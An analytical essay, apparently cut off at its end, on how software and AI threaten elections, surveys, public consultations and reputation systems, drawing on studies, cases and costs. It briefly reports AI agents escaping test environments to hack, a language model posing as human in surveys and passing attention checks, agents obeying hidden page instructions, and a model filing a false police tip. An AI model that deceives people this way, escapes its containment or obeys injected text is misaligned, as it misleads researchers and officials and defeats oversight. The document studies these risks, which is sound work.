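Election officials register voters, check who they are, let them vote, count the ballots and audit the count. Registration is mostly data processing, so software can reach it easily. US federal law requires each state to keep a single electronic list with a unique number for every voter (Morse, Orey and Bautista, *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance*, 2025). Applicants give a driver's licence number or, if they have none, the last four digits of their Social Security number. A program can fill in forms for any number of invented people, but it can't make up ID numbers that match government records.

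Federal law also slows removals. Officials who think a voter has moved must send a notice, and if the voter doesn't reply, they must keep the name on the list until the voter has missed two general elections. So nobody can quickly get thousands of people removed just by reporting that they have moved.

At a polling station, officials check identity moments before the voter casts a ballot. Software could help an attacker choose names or forge identity cards, but casting the 10,000 false votes in the earlier example would still take about 385 people a full day.

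Counting is more exposed, since a malicious program in a ballot scanner could miscount thousands of votes as easily as one. Paper records protect against this. According to America 2.0's *Election 2026* (2026), a tracker of risks to the November midterms, about 99% of American voters would cast a paper ballot or get a paper record, and every state has a law requiring an audit that checks machine counts against the paper.

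If a program switches 1% of the votes and auditors compare 300 randomly chosen ballots with the machine's record of each, the chance that all 300 match is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. With 1,000 ballots, it is about 0.004%. Auditors need about the same size sample for ten million votes as for 100,000. Some audits instead check whole batches of ballots in a few places, which can make scattered errors harder to find. An audit also can't help if the paper ballots themselves are false.

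### Paper, post and phones

People who vote by post don't visit a polling station, but they still fill in a paper ballot. Four US federal agencies, including the FBI and NIST, have compared posted ballots with electronic ones. To change a posted ballot, an attacker has to get hold of the envelope, alter the contents and put it back in the mail, which limits the attack to a small number of ballots. An attacker could tamper with large numbers of electronic ballots within seconds, from anywhere in the world. The agencies rate sending blank ballots electronically as low risk and returning completed ones electronically as high risk, even with security controls. Verified Voting (2026), a nonprofit, cited their assessment when it opposed a Maryland bill that would let certain voters return ballots over the internet.

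Software can do part of the work of postal voting fraud, such as requesting thousands of ballots in other people's names, but it can't collect them from letterboxes. Officials would probably notice 5,000 ballots going to one address, and if the ballots go to 5,000 different addresses, somebody has to visit each one.

Internet voting removes this physical work. In January 2026, Princeton CITP published *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections*, a statement signed by 21 computer scientists. Malicious software could change votes on the voter's phone, on the server that receives them, or in the county office that prints them for counting. The scientists accept that paper ballots aren't perfectly secure either. Their main objection is that one attacker could alter a very large number of internet votes at once, whereas people who try large-scale fraud with absentee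 ballots are typically convicted.

Malicious software also threatens online banking, but customers can spot a false payment on their statement and the bank can reverse it. A secret ballot leaves no such statement. "End-to-end verifiable" voting systems try to provide a substitute by letting voters check that the system recorded their choices correctly. The signatories argue that few voters will bother to check, and that those who find an error can't prove it. Suppose an attacker changes 5,000 of 100,000 votes and 2% of voters check theirs. About 100 people will complain, the other 4,900 will never know, and officials can't cancel an election over 100 unproven complaints.

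A receipt that proves to a voter how their vote was recorded would also prove it to someone who wants to buy the vote. The buyer could then use a website to make offers, check receipts and send payments. They would no longer have to trace ballots, but they would still have to advertise an illegal offer.

Bradley Tusk, a political strategist, is the main American advocate of voting by phone. His Mobile Voting Foundation (2025), which wants to make voting easier, funded an open-source protocol called VoteSecure and announced its release in November 2025. According to StateScoop's *Creators of the new and open-source VoteSecure*, Tusk has spent years testing internet voting in minor elections and hopes the protocol will reinvigorate American democracy. A month after the release, Princeton CITP's *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025) concluded that secure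 mobile voting was not within reach.

Two of VoteSecure's developers, Joe Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman, replied that they shared many of their critics' goals, including resistance to coercion, but disagreed about "what is achievable—and meaningful—in unsupervised voting environments". The January statement's signatories took this as an admission that the criticism was accurate. They added that VoteSecure's checking feature would allow automated vote-buying, and that two researchers had just found a new way to steal votes in it.

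The developers have a better case where the alternative is email or fax, which some states already accept for completed ballots from groups such as military and overseas voters. A system that detects some tampering might improve on an email attachment. That would justify using it for people with no other way to return a ballot, the same limit the federal agencies would set, but not moving everyone else from paper to phones. Free Speech For People (2026), a campaign group opposed to internet voting, also points out that VoteSecure isn't a complete voting app. Companies would have to build it into their own products, and two had promised to start in 2026.

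Estonia has allowed internet voting for about two decades. Replying to a reader's comment on the January statement, one signatory said the Estonian system relies on an honest government and on national smart identity cards, which the United States doesn't have. The signatory said Estonia had long experience resisting Russian cyberattacks, but its voters' devices were still vulnerable.

Once an attacker is inside an internet voting system, an ordinary program can change the votes without AI. Getting in takes skill, so the protection now comes from computer security rather than tedious labour. General-purpose AI may weaken that protection. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes The Atlantic on AI agents that escaped their testing environments in the summer of 2026 and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks. Internet voting is therefore a clearer example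 of the danger of removing paper than of what narrow AI can do.

### A million and a half records

An attacker can change a voter's registration without breaking into a computer system. In *Voter Identity Theft* (2017), Sweeney, Yoo and Zang examined official voter websites as they stood in 2016. In 35 states and the District of Columbia, voters could change their records online after entering personal details such as a date of birth and a driver's licence number. The websites accepted anyone who entered the right details. They found that an impostor could buy all the necessary information from government offices, data brokers or criminals.

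A false change of address blocks a vote instead of adding one. On election day, the voter's name is missing from the list at their usual polling station, so they may have to cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they check whether it should count. In 2015, 24 states didn't count provisional ballots cast in the wrong precinct.

One percent of the voters on all 36 websites came to about 1.53 million people. At one minute each, changing their records by hand would take about 25,500 hours, or nearly 13 years of full-time work, and would cost $255,000 at $10 an hour. Sweeney and colleagues estimated that an attacker could rent computers to enter the changes for $553. Adding the personal data and the cost of getting past CAPTCHAs gave these totals:

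| Method | Total cost | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|
| Online, with some data from criminal markets | $10,081 | 0.7 cents |
| Online, with data from governments and brokers | $24,926 | 1.6 cents |
| The same, but paying people to solve CAPTCHAs | $44,681 | 2.9 cents |
| Online, if the date a licence was issued costs $1 to look up instead of one cent | $446,983 | 29 cents |
| By post | $771,246 | 50 cents |

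Personal data made up 95% of the $24,926, and the price of one detail could make the total 18 times higher. The estimate therefore reflects how cheaply Americans' personal information was sold more than how sophisticated the software was, and it leaves out the cost of programming. Sweeney and colleagues never submitted a false change. They tested their programs on websites that tell people where to vote, and assumed from this that a change of address would take about a minute.

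The attack needed no modern AI. The programs were simple enough for students new to programming to adapt. Only 11 of the websites had CAPTCHAs, and ordinary image or speech recognition could solve most of them. In March 2017 Google made one widely used type harder for software to solve, so the table includes the cost of paying people to do it. Sweeney and colleagues assumed at least $42 per thousand CAPTCHAs, many times what the solving services described earlier charged, so CAPTCHAs would probably add little to the cost of an attack today.

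### Would the changes have gone through?

Election officials objected that the study covered only the website. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Statement on Vulnerabilities in Online Voter Registration Systems* explains that a change submitted online doesn't automatically enter the voter database, because officials first confirm the voter's eligibility and address. In CyberScoop's *Election officials criticize Harvard study of voter registration vulnerabilities*, the heads of the two national associations of state election officials, from Indiana and Colorado, said that a person reviewed every change in their states. Both states also mailed a notice to the new address.

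As an example of an automatic safeguard, Colorado's elections director, Judd Choate, said the website had cut off an election official within minutes when she looked up one voter after another to see who still lived in her district. Yoo answered that an attacker could hide such activity by spreading it across many internet addresses. Sweeney and colleagues accepted that human reviewers might notice a surge of changes, but doubted that they would spot false ones that arrived a few at a time. Sending a notice to the new address is also a weak check because the attacker chooses that address, whereas a notice to the old address would reach the real voter.

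Choate also argued that the weakness wasn't specific to the internet, since an impostor could send the same details on a paper form. Sweeney and colleagues agreed, but postage alone for 1.5 million forms would cost about $750,000, and staff would have to type them all in. Officials have caught fraud on paper forms before, as in Indiana, where county staff noticed irregularities in a batch from one registration group and prosecutors charged 12 of its employees. A Pennsylvania election official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) that the study was valuable for pointing out possible weaknesses.

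The officials said there was no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. Colorado's only complaint about a false online change concerned a woman's party registration, apparently changed by her ex-husband. But in a larger case in Riverside County, California, somebody used Social Security numbers and other personal details to change the party registration of perhaps hundreds of voters before the Republican primary of 7 June 2016. Only registered Republicans could vote in that primary, so most of the affected voters received provisional ballots, which then didn't count.

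The district attorney confirmed that someone had made the changes without the voters' consent, but the state hadn't kept good enough records to identify the computers involved. Sweeney and colleagues point out that one person could change a few hundred records by hand, so the one known case on this scale doesn't show that anybody used automation.

It does suggest how visible a larger attack would be. In a state with four million registered voters, an attacker might submit false address changes for 1% of them, or 40,000 people. If officials catch half the changes and 60% of the remaining voters turn up, 12,000 people will have a problem at the polling station. Officials nationwide counted 62% of provisional ballots in full in 2016. At that rate, about 4,560 of these voters would lose all or part of their vote. If 80% of them supported one of two candidates, that candidate would lose a net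 total of about 2,700 votes out of 2.4 million, or about 0.1%.

Few elections are that close. A couple of hundred phone calls were enough to alert the Republican Party in Riverside County, so 12,000 confused voters in one day would be hard to overlook. But by then officials would have no time to repair the register, and an attacker who only wanted chaos would already have succeeded.

California began keeping more detailed records in 2017 because of the Riverside case. That August, ten states told Sweeney and colleagues that they could trace and reverse changes to their databases, and six said they mailed notices to voters' old or new addresses. Other states may have had these safeguards without reporting them, and some of the safeguards predated the study. Less public evidence shows what states have changed since, so the 2016 prices are not a reliable estimate of what an attack would cost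 in 2026.

Federal help with election security has declined. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used to run a national operations room on federal election days, where officials from different states could compare problems. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency would be largely absent in November 2026. CISA did publish a security plan 40 days before the vote, but election officials called it too late, according to ABC News' *40 days to midterms* (2026). Without the operations room, officials might find it harder to recognise a small number of false changes in each of many states as one attack.

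### How much fraud there has been

Proven voter fraud in the United States is very rare. After the 2020 presidential election, the Associated Press looked for every potential case in the six states where Donald Trump disputed the result. It found fewer than 475 among about 25.5 million votes, or fewer than two in 100,000. Morse and colleagues report that audits have found very few non-citizens on the voter rolls.

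Double voting is harder to measure, because two people can share a name and date of birth. *One Person, One Vote* estimated that about one in 4,000 voters voted twice in the 2012 presidential election, but said the true rate might be lower because clerks sometimes record the wrong person as having voted. It also found that one method of removing apparent duplicates from the rolls could obstruct about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

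These low rates fit the idea that labour and the risk of prison protect elections, but they don't show which matters more. Because people carried out most of this fraud by hand, the rates also don't rule out a new kind of attack. The measured rates are close to zero, so a sudden rise from an automated attack would stand out if officials were measuring the right thing. None of these figures include blocked votes.

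### The predicted AI elections

Many experts expected AI to disrupt the 2024 American election. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), it "was supposed to be" the first AI election, with warnings that deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud would flood voters. The best-known attempt to use AI to stop people from voting came early that year. Thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November instead of voting in the January primary. Biden won the primary easily, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. AI contributed only the imitation of Biden's voice, since automated calls were already cheap.

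The following year, more than 100 national elections were held around the world. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) reports that people misused AI during these campaigns for financial scams, attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated disinformation. Only the attempts to reduce turnout were aimed at stopping people from voting, and these attempts alone don't show that anyone stayed at home.

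Campaigns openly used AI in the US midterms of November 2026. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*), which implies a 2024 total of about $62,000 or less. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the advertisements, and the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often imitated by deepfakes, won a Senate seat in Texas. These results don't prove that the advertisements had no effect, since a party can lose for many reasons. Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

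A chatbot can also accidentally keep someone from voting by giving them the wrong date or polling place. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes tests in which chatbots' answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate 92% to 95% of the time, and less often in Spanish. Only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them had asked one practical question, between four and six adults in every 1,000 would have received a wrong answer. Fewer would have lost their vote as a result, because some would have noticed the mistake in time and others never intended to vote.

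Tests before the US midterms showed how easily someone could fake evidence of election fraud. Several chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to The Atlantic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a related study in which chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

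On election day, genuine faults caused more trouble. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* that equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims of Democratic interference, and that a bomb threat briefly moved voting outdoors at a polling place in Ohio. Open Measures, a research group that monitors social media, found in *After the Vote* that thousands of accounts spread suspicions about power cuts and faulty machines. The rumours faded after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. He later cast doubt on the voting machines again, but Open Measures saw no sign that this gained wide support online or led to street protests.

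A broken scanner was enough to start the rumours, without a deepfake or a botnet, and a politician's statement did more than any detector to quieten them. Public reports from the weeks after the midterms describe no automated attack that changed a vote count. A small attack on the registers could have gone unnoticed, but the disruption that forecasters feared didn't happen, even though the tools were cheap and widely available.

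### Romania's cancelled election

Romania annulled a presidential election in 2024 because of suspected online manipulation, though nobody had shown that any ballot was false. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had trailed in the polls, won the first round in November with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later the president released intelligence documents describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, including some 25,000 accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote. The court annulled the election on 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round.

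The documents described paid influencers and coordinated accounts, neither of which requires advanced AI. 25,000 accounts would cost $2,500 to phone-verify at ten cents each, the average price on X. TikTok's price may differ, and some of the accounts may have belonged to real supporters. Nobody established how many votes the campaign won. Romanian journalists later reported that the National Liberal Party, one of Georgescu's opponents, had paid for part of the online promotion that ended up helping him, which makes it harder to say who was manipulating whom.

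In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone. Romania voted again that May. The authorities had barred Georgescu from standing, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won.

The court may have been right that the campaign was unfair, but its decision cancelled more than nine million votes without anyone having to tamper with the register or the ballot boxes. That is about six times the number of registrations in Sweeney and colleagues' nationwide attack.

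## Surveys, petitions and public comments

Romania could repeat its election because officials had a register of everyone entitled to vote. Most online surveys, petitions and public consultations have no such list. Anyone may answer, and tedium is often the main thing that stops one person from answering 1,000 times.

In 2016, a petition on the British Parliament's website called for a second referendum on leaving the European Union. Signing it required a name, an email address and a postcode. Staff removed about 77,000 false signatures. More than 39,000 signatures listed Vatican City as the signer's location, though it has fewer than 1,000 residents. Simple scripts were enough to add the names, and the false signatures would have been harder to detect if they had listed a plausible location, such as Leeds.

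*Public opinion trends in American society* argues that AI threatens surveys much more when it can volunteer for them than when researchers choose the participants beforehand. A pollster who writes to randomly chosen addresses has something close to a register, because a bot can't answer unless someone who received a letter lets it. Many cheaper polls instead use opt-in panels, whose members sign up online and earn a small payment for each survey.

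A survey with a public link is the most exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that opened in Australia in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of the responses.

### The respondent that always typed 17

Those researchers noticed the problem because of the sudden flood. A few false answers in a large survey would be harder to spot, especially if each one made sense. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), Dartmouth College political scientist Sean Westwood tested whether a language model could produce such answers.

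For each trial, Westwood's program invented a person with an age, sex, race, education, income, party and home state, chosen in roughly the proportions found in the US population. It gave the model this persona, the current question and all the earlier questions and answers, so that its answers would be consistent. For example, an 88-year-old woman with grown-up children would later say that she spent no time at children's sports matches. A prompt of about 500 words told the model to stay in character and keep its answers short, but not how to answer any particular question. Other software could then fill in the web page, pausing as if to read, moving the mouse and making typing mistakes.

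Surveys often include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular option, to catch people who click without reading. Westwood tested a language model on 20 of these checks, using 300 personas for each, and it made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials. Asked to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that would have revealed unusual abilities, such as writing FORTRAN code. However, it named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considered unrealistically high.

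When Westwood added one sentence to the prompt telling the model to favour the Republicans, the share of personas backing the Republican candidate for president in 2028 rose from 38.3% to 97.3%. The personas' reported party loyalties stayed much the same, so a pollster who checked the mix of Democrats and Republicans would have seen nothing unusual.

Westwood generated the answers for these trials without running the software that fills in web pages, to save time. The 99.8% therefore measures how well the model answered questions, not how often it would get through a live survey. Westwood also showed the whole system completing a survey on pages that displayed a badge for a common bot check.

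The model was OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model doing a single job. Much smaller models can now do that job too. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Three of the agents used free models that ran on one powerful desktop computer, so the only running cost was electricity. These three did about as well as the commercial agents, though every agent failed at least one check. All three also followed a hidden instruction on the page that people couldn't see, and their written answers differed more from people's than the commercial agents' did.

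### Seventeen answers out of 1,600

Westwood also looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 false answers in each would have changed which candidate was ahead. At about five cents per answer, that would have cost between 50 cents and $2.60.

A few false answers can change which candidate leads a poll because each respondent represents many voters. About 155 million people voted in that election, so each of 1,600 respondents represents nearly 100,000 voters. Suppose 784 respondents (49%) support candidate A and 768 (48%) support candidate B, a difference of 16 people. Adding 17 false answers for B would put B ahead by one person, and adding 33 would give B a lead of one percentage point. A one-point lead in the election itself would take about 1.5 million votes.

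However, careful readers already treat a one-point lead in a poll this size as a tie. If A really led by one point among all voters, an honest random sample of 1,600 would still put B ahead about a third of the time. Westwood calculated that moving the new leader outside the margin of error would take only 55 to 97 false answers.

People who follow elections closely usually look at averages of many polls. Westwood simulated an attack on five polls out of ten and found that fewer than 30 false answers in each sample of 1,500 could make a narrow lead look like a tie. Thirty answers in each of the five polls would shift those polls by about two points and the average of all ten by about one. All 150 answers would cost $7.50. On less popular subjects there may be only one poll, so there is no average to reduce the effect of false answers.

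The five cents doesn't cover getting into the sample. The research platform Prolific has about 102,000 active members in the United States, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). If a pollster chose 1,600 people at random from a panel of that size, an attacker would need about 1,080 fake members to get an average of 17 into the sample. Each fake account would have to pass the panel's identity checks and stay in good standing until the poll.

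### Passing a survey and surviving on a panel

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly object that Westwood's agent completed a survey that somebody had handed to it, which is much easier than joining a panel and taking surveys there month after month. Well-run panels keep a long record of each member's devices and behaviour, and look for groups of accounts that act alike. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026, and the team published it themselves. They disclosed that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

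Westwood published the code that generates and analyses the answers, but withheld the scripts that submit them to a survey website, to prevent misuse. The critics' further complaint, that nobody could check the results because the code was withheld, is therefore only partly fair. Other researchers can check the 99.8% figure, but they can't use Westwood's own system to test whether it would survive on a panel, which is the point in dispute.

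The third complaint is that nobody had shown much contamination in real surveys. Westwood and Samuel Frederick had already offered some evidence in a letter to PNAS in February 2026. They were replying to *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026), which reported suspiciously machine-like reaction times among 39 participants in an online experiment. Westwood and Frederick checked one platform for answers that people had pasted in or typed implausibly fast. According to Sehgal and colleagues, they projected that AI assistance in 4.4% of responses would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points.

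Rothschild and colleagues object that the letter didn't include the questionnaire, the sampling method or the analysis, and that ordinary quality controls might have removed many of the suspect answers. This evidence also doesn't match Westwood's original warning, because someone who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot is usually still a real person with one account, and can't add 17 votes to a poll.

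### How much contamination there is

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published better evidence in October 2026, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to find out which ones humans would fail by mistake, then used the five best on seven survey platforms. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms, and 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which has since stopped accepting new customers. The platform samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents each, and the difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. Some of the failures may also have been people who pasted in answers.

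If agents as good as Westwood's were common, these tests might have missed them. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked outside experts to build agents that could escape detection. Six agents whose designers hadn't seen the tests were all caught. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught, although it didn't attempt one of the five tests. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

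Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent couldn't make money from surveys. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the study, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) find this "not very reassuring" because AI keeps getting cheaper. The price is also much less of an obstacle to someone who wants to rig a poll rather than earn money. At $6.23 each, Westwood's 52 answers would cost $324. The attacker's bigger problems would be learning the tests in advance and getting enough fake members into the sample.

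Two other studies found even less AI use. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes one by Prolific's researchers, who flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and hadn't let outsiders test its detector.

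Sehgal and colleagues measured AI use without a detector, from the chat histories and survey records of 408 Prolific members who used ChatGPT every week and agreed to share both. AI had helped with 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, and 21 people accounted for nearly two-thirds of the AI-assisted submissions. This is good evidence about ordinary members, though most of them also used other chatbots that the study couldn't see. It is much weaker evidence about organised fraud, because someone running hundreds of fake accounts would be unlikely to share their chat history. Participants also rarely faced a penalty for using AI, as researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 with a payment decision where the instructions had clearly banned AI.

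People can do the same damage. Leib Litman, who co-founded the survey company CloudResearch, investigated Mechanical Turk accounts that gave bot-like answers. His team showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal, and 96% used the Indian names, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Litman then interviewed some of the account holders on video and found that they were people in other countries, often with poor English, who took American surveys for money. Low-paid workers had got past the checks before AI did, as they had with CAPTCHAs.

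Westwood has shown that sensible answers are no longer evidence that a respondent is human, and that attention checks don't reliably catch language models. The critics are right that passing as human in a survey is not the same as getting into a well-run panel, and the field studies suggest that agents are still rare on the better panels. Nobody has publicly documented an AI agent flipping a national election poll. For surveys with an open link and no list of participants, Westwood's warning already looks justified.

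### Eighteen million fake comments

Anyone can usually respond to a government consultation, as with a survey shared through an open link. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments, and in 2021, after an investigation lasting several years, the New York attorney general's office reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

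The broadband industry had paid $4.2 million, or about 49 cents per comment, for a campaign that submitted more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. The money went to marketing firms that were supposed to find willing members of the public, for instance by offering gift cards. Nearly all the firms instead made up people's consent and attached their real names to prepared messages. One used personal details leaked in a data breach. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

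On the other side, one 19-year-old student submitted about 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, using a simple program and names from an online generator. Typing them by hand at two minutes each would have taken about 128 years of full-time work. The FCC's website didn't check that a commenter existed or had agreed to comment, so the only real barrier was the tedium of entering comments, which neither side needed AI to avoid.

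The FCC voted for repeal that December. The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, because US agencies have to consider the arguments in comments and don't treat comments as votes. In principle, a good argument carries the same weight whether one person makes it or a million do. But politicians and journalists quote the totals, and staff have to sort through everything that arrives.

In 2017 it was still possible to separate genuine comments from fakes because most of the fakes used templates. Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, set aside the form letters and duplicates and found that 99.7% of the roughly 800,000 comments with unique wording opposed the repeal. His method relied on original comments taking effort to write, and a language model removes that effort.

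### When every comment is different

In 2019, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, a small language model that could barely hold a conversation, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance programme. He submitted them to the federal website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments received, and then told officials so they could remove the fake comments. People who later tried to tell these comments from human ones did no better than guessing.

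Schneier and Sanders warned in *Defending against AI Lobbyists* (Schneier on Security, February 2023) that lobbyists could use AI to write comments on regulations in bulk. Something similar happened in 2025, when the air-quality agency for greater Los Angeles received more than 20,000 comments against its proposed rules to reduce the use of gas water heaters and furnaces. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments came through an AI-powered campaign service. When the agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they knew nothing about the message in their name.

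The agency's board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. It is unclear whether the campaign changed the result, because the gas industry and many local businesses also opposed the rules. Three denials from a small sample are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were false, and many may have come from real people who agreed with the text.

AI-written comments are hard to police because some of them express the views of real people. The Guardian reported in November 2025 on a British service that charges £45 to write objections to planning applications using AI. Its customers are residents with real complaints, and some could never have afforded a planning consultant. Rejecting all AI-written text would exclude them, so a consultation that accepts it needs another way to check that each sender exists and agreed to send the comment.

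AI models can submit false information even when nobody is trying to cheat. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this in October, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. According to Fortune, the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". One false tip did little harm, but police can't easily protect a tip line against thousands. Asking for identification would put off frightened witnesses, and detectives who ignore tips that look machine-written may miss a real one from someone who used a chatbot to translate it.

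## Reviews, ratings and online reputation

A reputation system turns past ratings or conduct into a score that others use to decide whom to trust. On a typical shopping site, customers leave star ratings, and the site decides which ones to count and shows the average beside the seller's name. This rating carries over from one customer to the next, whereas a poll or public consultation ends on a set date. A good average brings in more customers, so sellers have a reason both to behave well and to cheat.

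A dishonest seller can buy fake positive reviews, and a rival can post fake negative ones. Lowering an average often takes fewer fake ratings than raising it. If a seller has 1,000 ratings that average 4.5 stars, 167 one-star ratings will pull the average down to 4.0. The seller would then need about 1,170 new five-star ratings to get back to 4.5. A seller with the same average but only ten ratings would drop below 4.0 after two one-star ratings.

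Sellers whose scores are too low to recover can start again with a new account for only the price of the account, often a few cents. Checking reviews, however carefully, does not prevent this.

### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used a simple game to study what happens when people can change their names for free. Members of a large group meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains one point. If only one cheats, the cheater gains two points and the other loses one. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Members can see the record attached to each other's current name. After each round, some members leave and new ones join.

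If names are permanent, the group can keep everyone honest by punishing cheats in the next round. Cheating earns a player one extra point now but leaves them two points worse off in the next round, when they lose a point instead of gaining one. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can return under a new name, look like any other newcomer and escape the punishment.

The group can respond by treating all newcomers badly. Established members cheat each newcomer once, and the newcomer accepts this in return for better treatment later. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". It deters cheating because anyone who abandons a name with a bad reputation will be cheated again under the new one, but honest newcomers are cheated too. Suppose members stay for ten rounds on average, so that a tenth of them are new at any time. About 18% of meetings will then pair a newcomer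 with an established member, and each of those meetings produces one point in total instead of two. The group therefore loses about 9% of what it would gain if everyone cooperated.

A group could avoid this loss by agreeing to stop cooperating permanently if anyone cheats once. In theory the threat is enough to keep everyone honest, but one prankster or one mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that when a few members are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large group can do much better than distrusting newcomers. An entry fee lets a group trust newcomers from the start, but keeps out people who would gain little from joining.

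Their paper describes a real case from an online support group for parents of premature babies. A girl who said she was 15 had deceived the group's roughly 400 members for months. Afterwards many parents stopped posting, and the group asked members for information so that a coordinator could check that they really had premature children. The suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

### Ten fake raters in a small network

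*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) showed that no "symmetric" scoring rule can resist fake identities. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that swapping everyone's names would make no difference. An ordinary star average is symmetric. If an attacker builds a complete copy of the network out of fake accounts, the copy of the most trusted member has the same pattern of ratings as the original. A symmetric rule must therefore give both the same score, which leaves the attacker with a top-rated account.

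Rules that start from a person's own experience can do better. Suppose Ana wants to buy from Dan, whom she has never met. Based on past dealings, she gives Ben 3 points of trust and Carla 2. Ben gives Dan 2 points and Carla gives him 1. A simple rule adds up all the points Dan has received. A flow rule treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the number of points, and measures how much trust could flow from Ana to Dan. Two points can reach him through Ben and one through Carla, so both rules initially give Dan a score of 3.

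| What Dan does | Score if the site adds up all points | Score if trust must flow from Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Adds ten fake raters who give him 5 points each | 53 | 3 |
| Also persuades Carla to give one fake rater 1 point | 53 | 4 |

The fake raters don't change Dan's flow score by themselves, because no trust reaches them from Ana. When Carla is fooled, his score rises by one point. Even if he adds a million fakes, it can't exceed 5, the total trust Ana has given to Ben and Carla. The friendship-based defences described earlier use the same idea.

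The flow rule has drawbacks. An honest seller whom none of Ana's contacts has dealt with scores zero, so newcomers are still at a disadvantage. Buyers also see different scores for the same seller, which rules out a single public star rating. If Ben competes with Dan, he can cut Dan's score from 3 to 1 by withdrawing his own rating, without using any fakes.

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no reputation system can be widely applicable, free of any trusted authority and resistant to fake identities at once. They try to limit what an attacker can gain from fake identities instead of preventing them entirely. Most shopping sites use a public average and rely on catching false ratings, so the labour of writing ones that escape detection matters again.

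### A small network that wrote restaurant reviews

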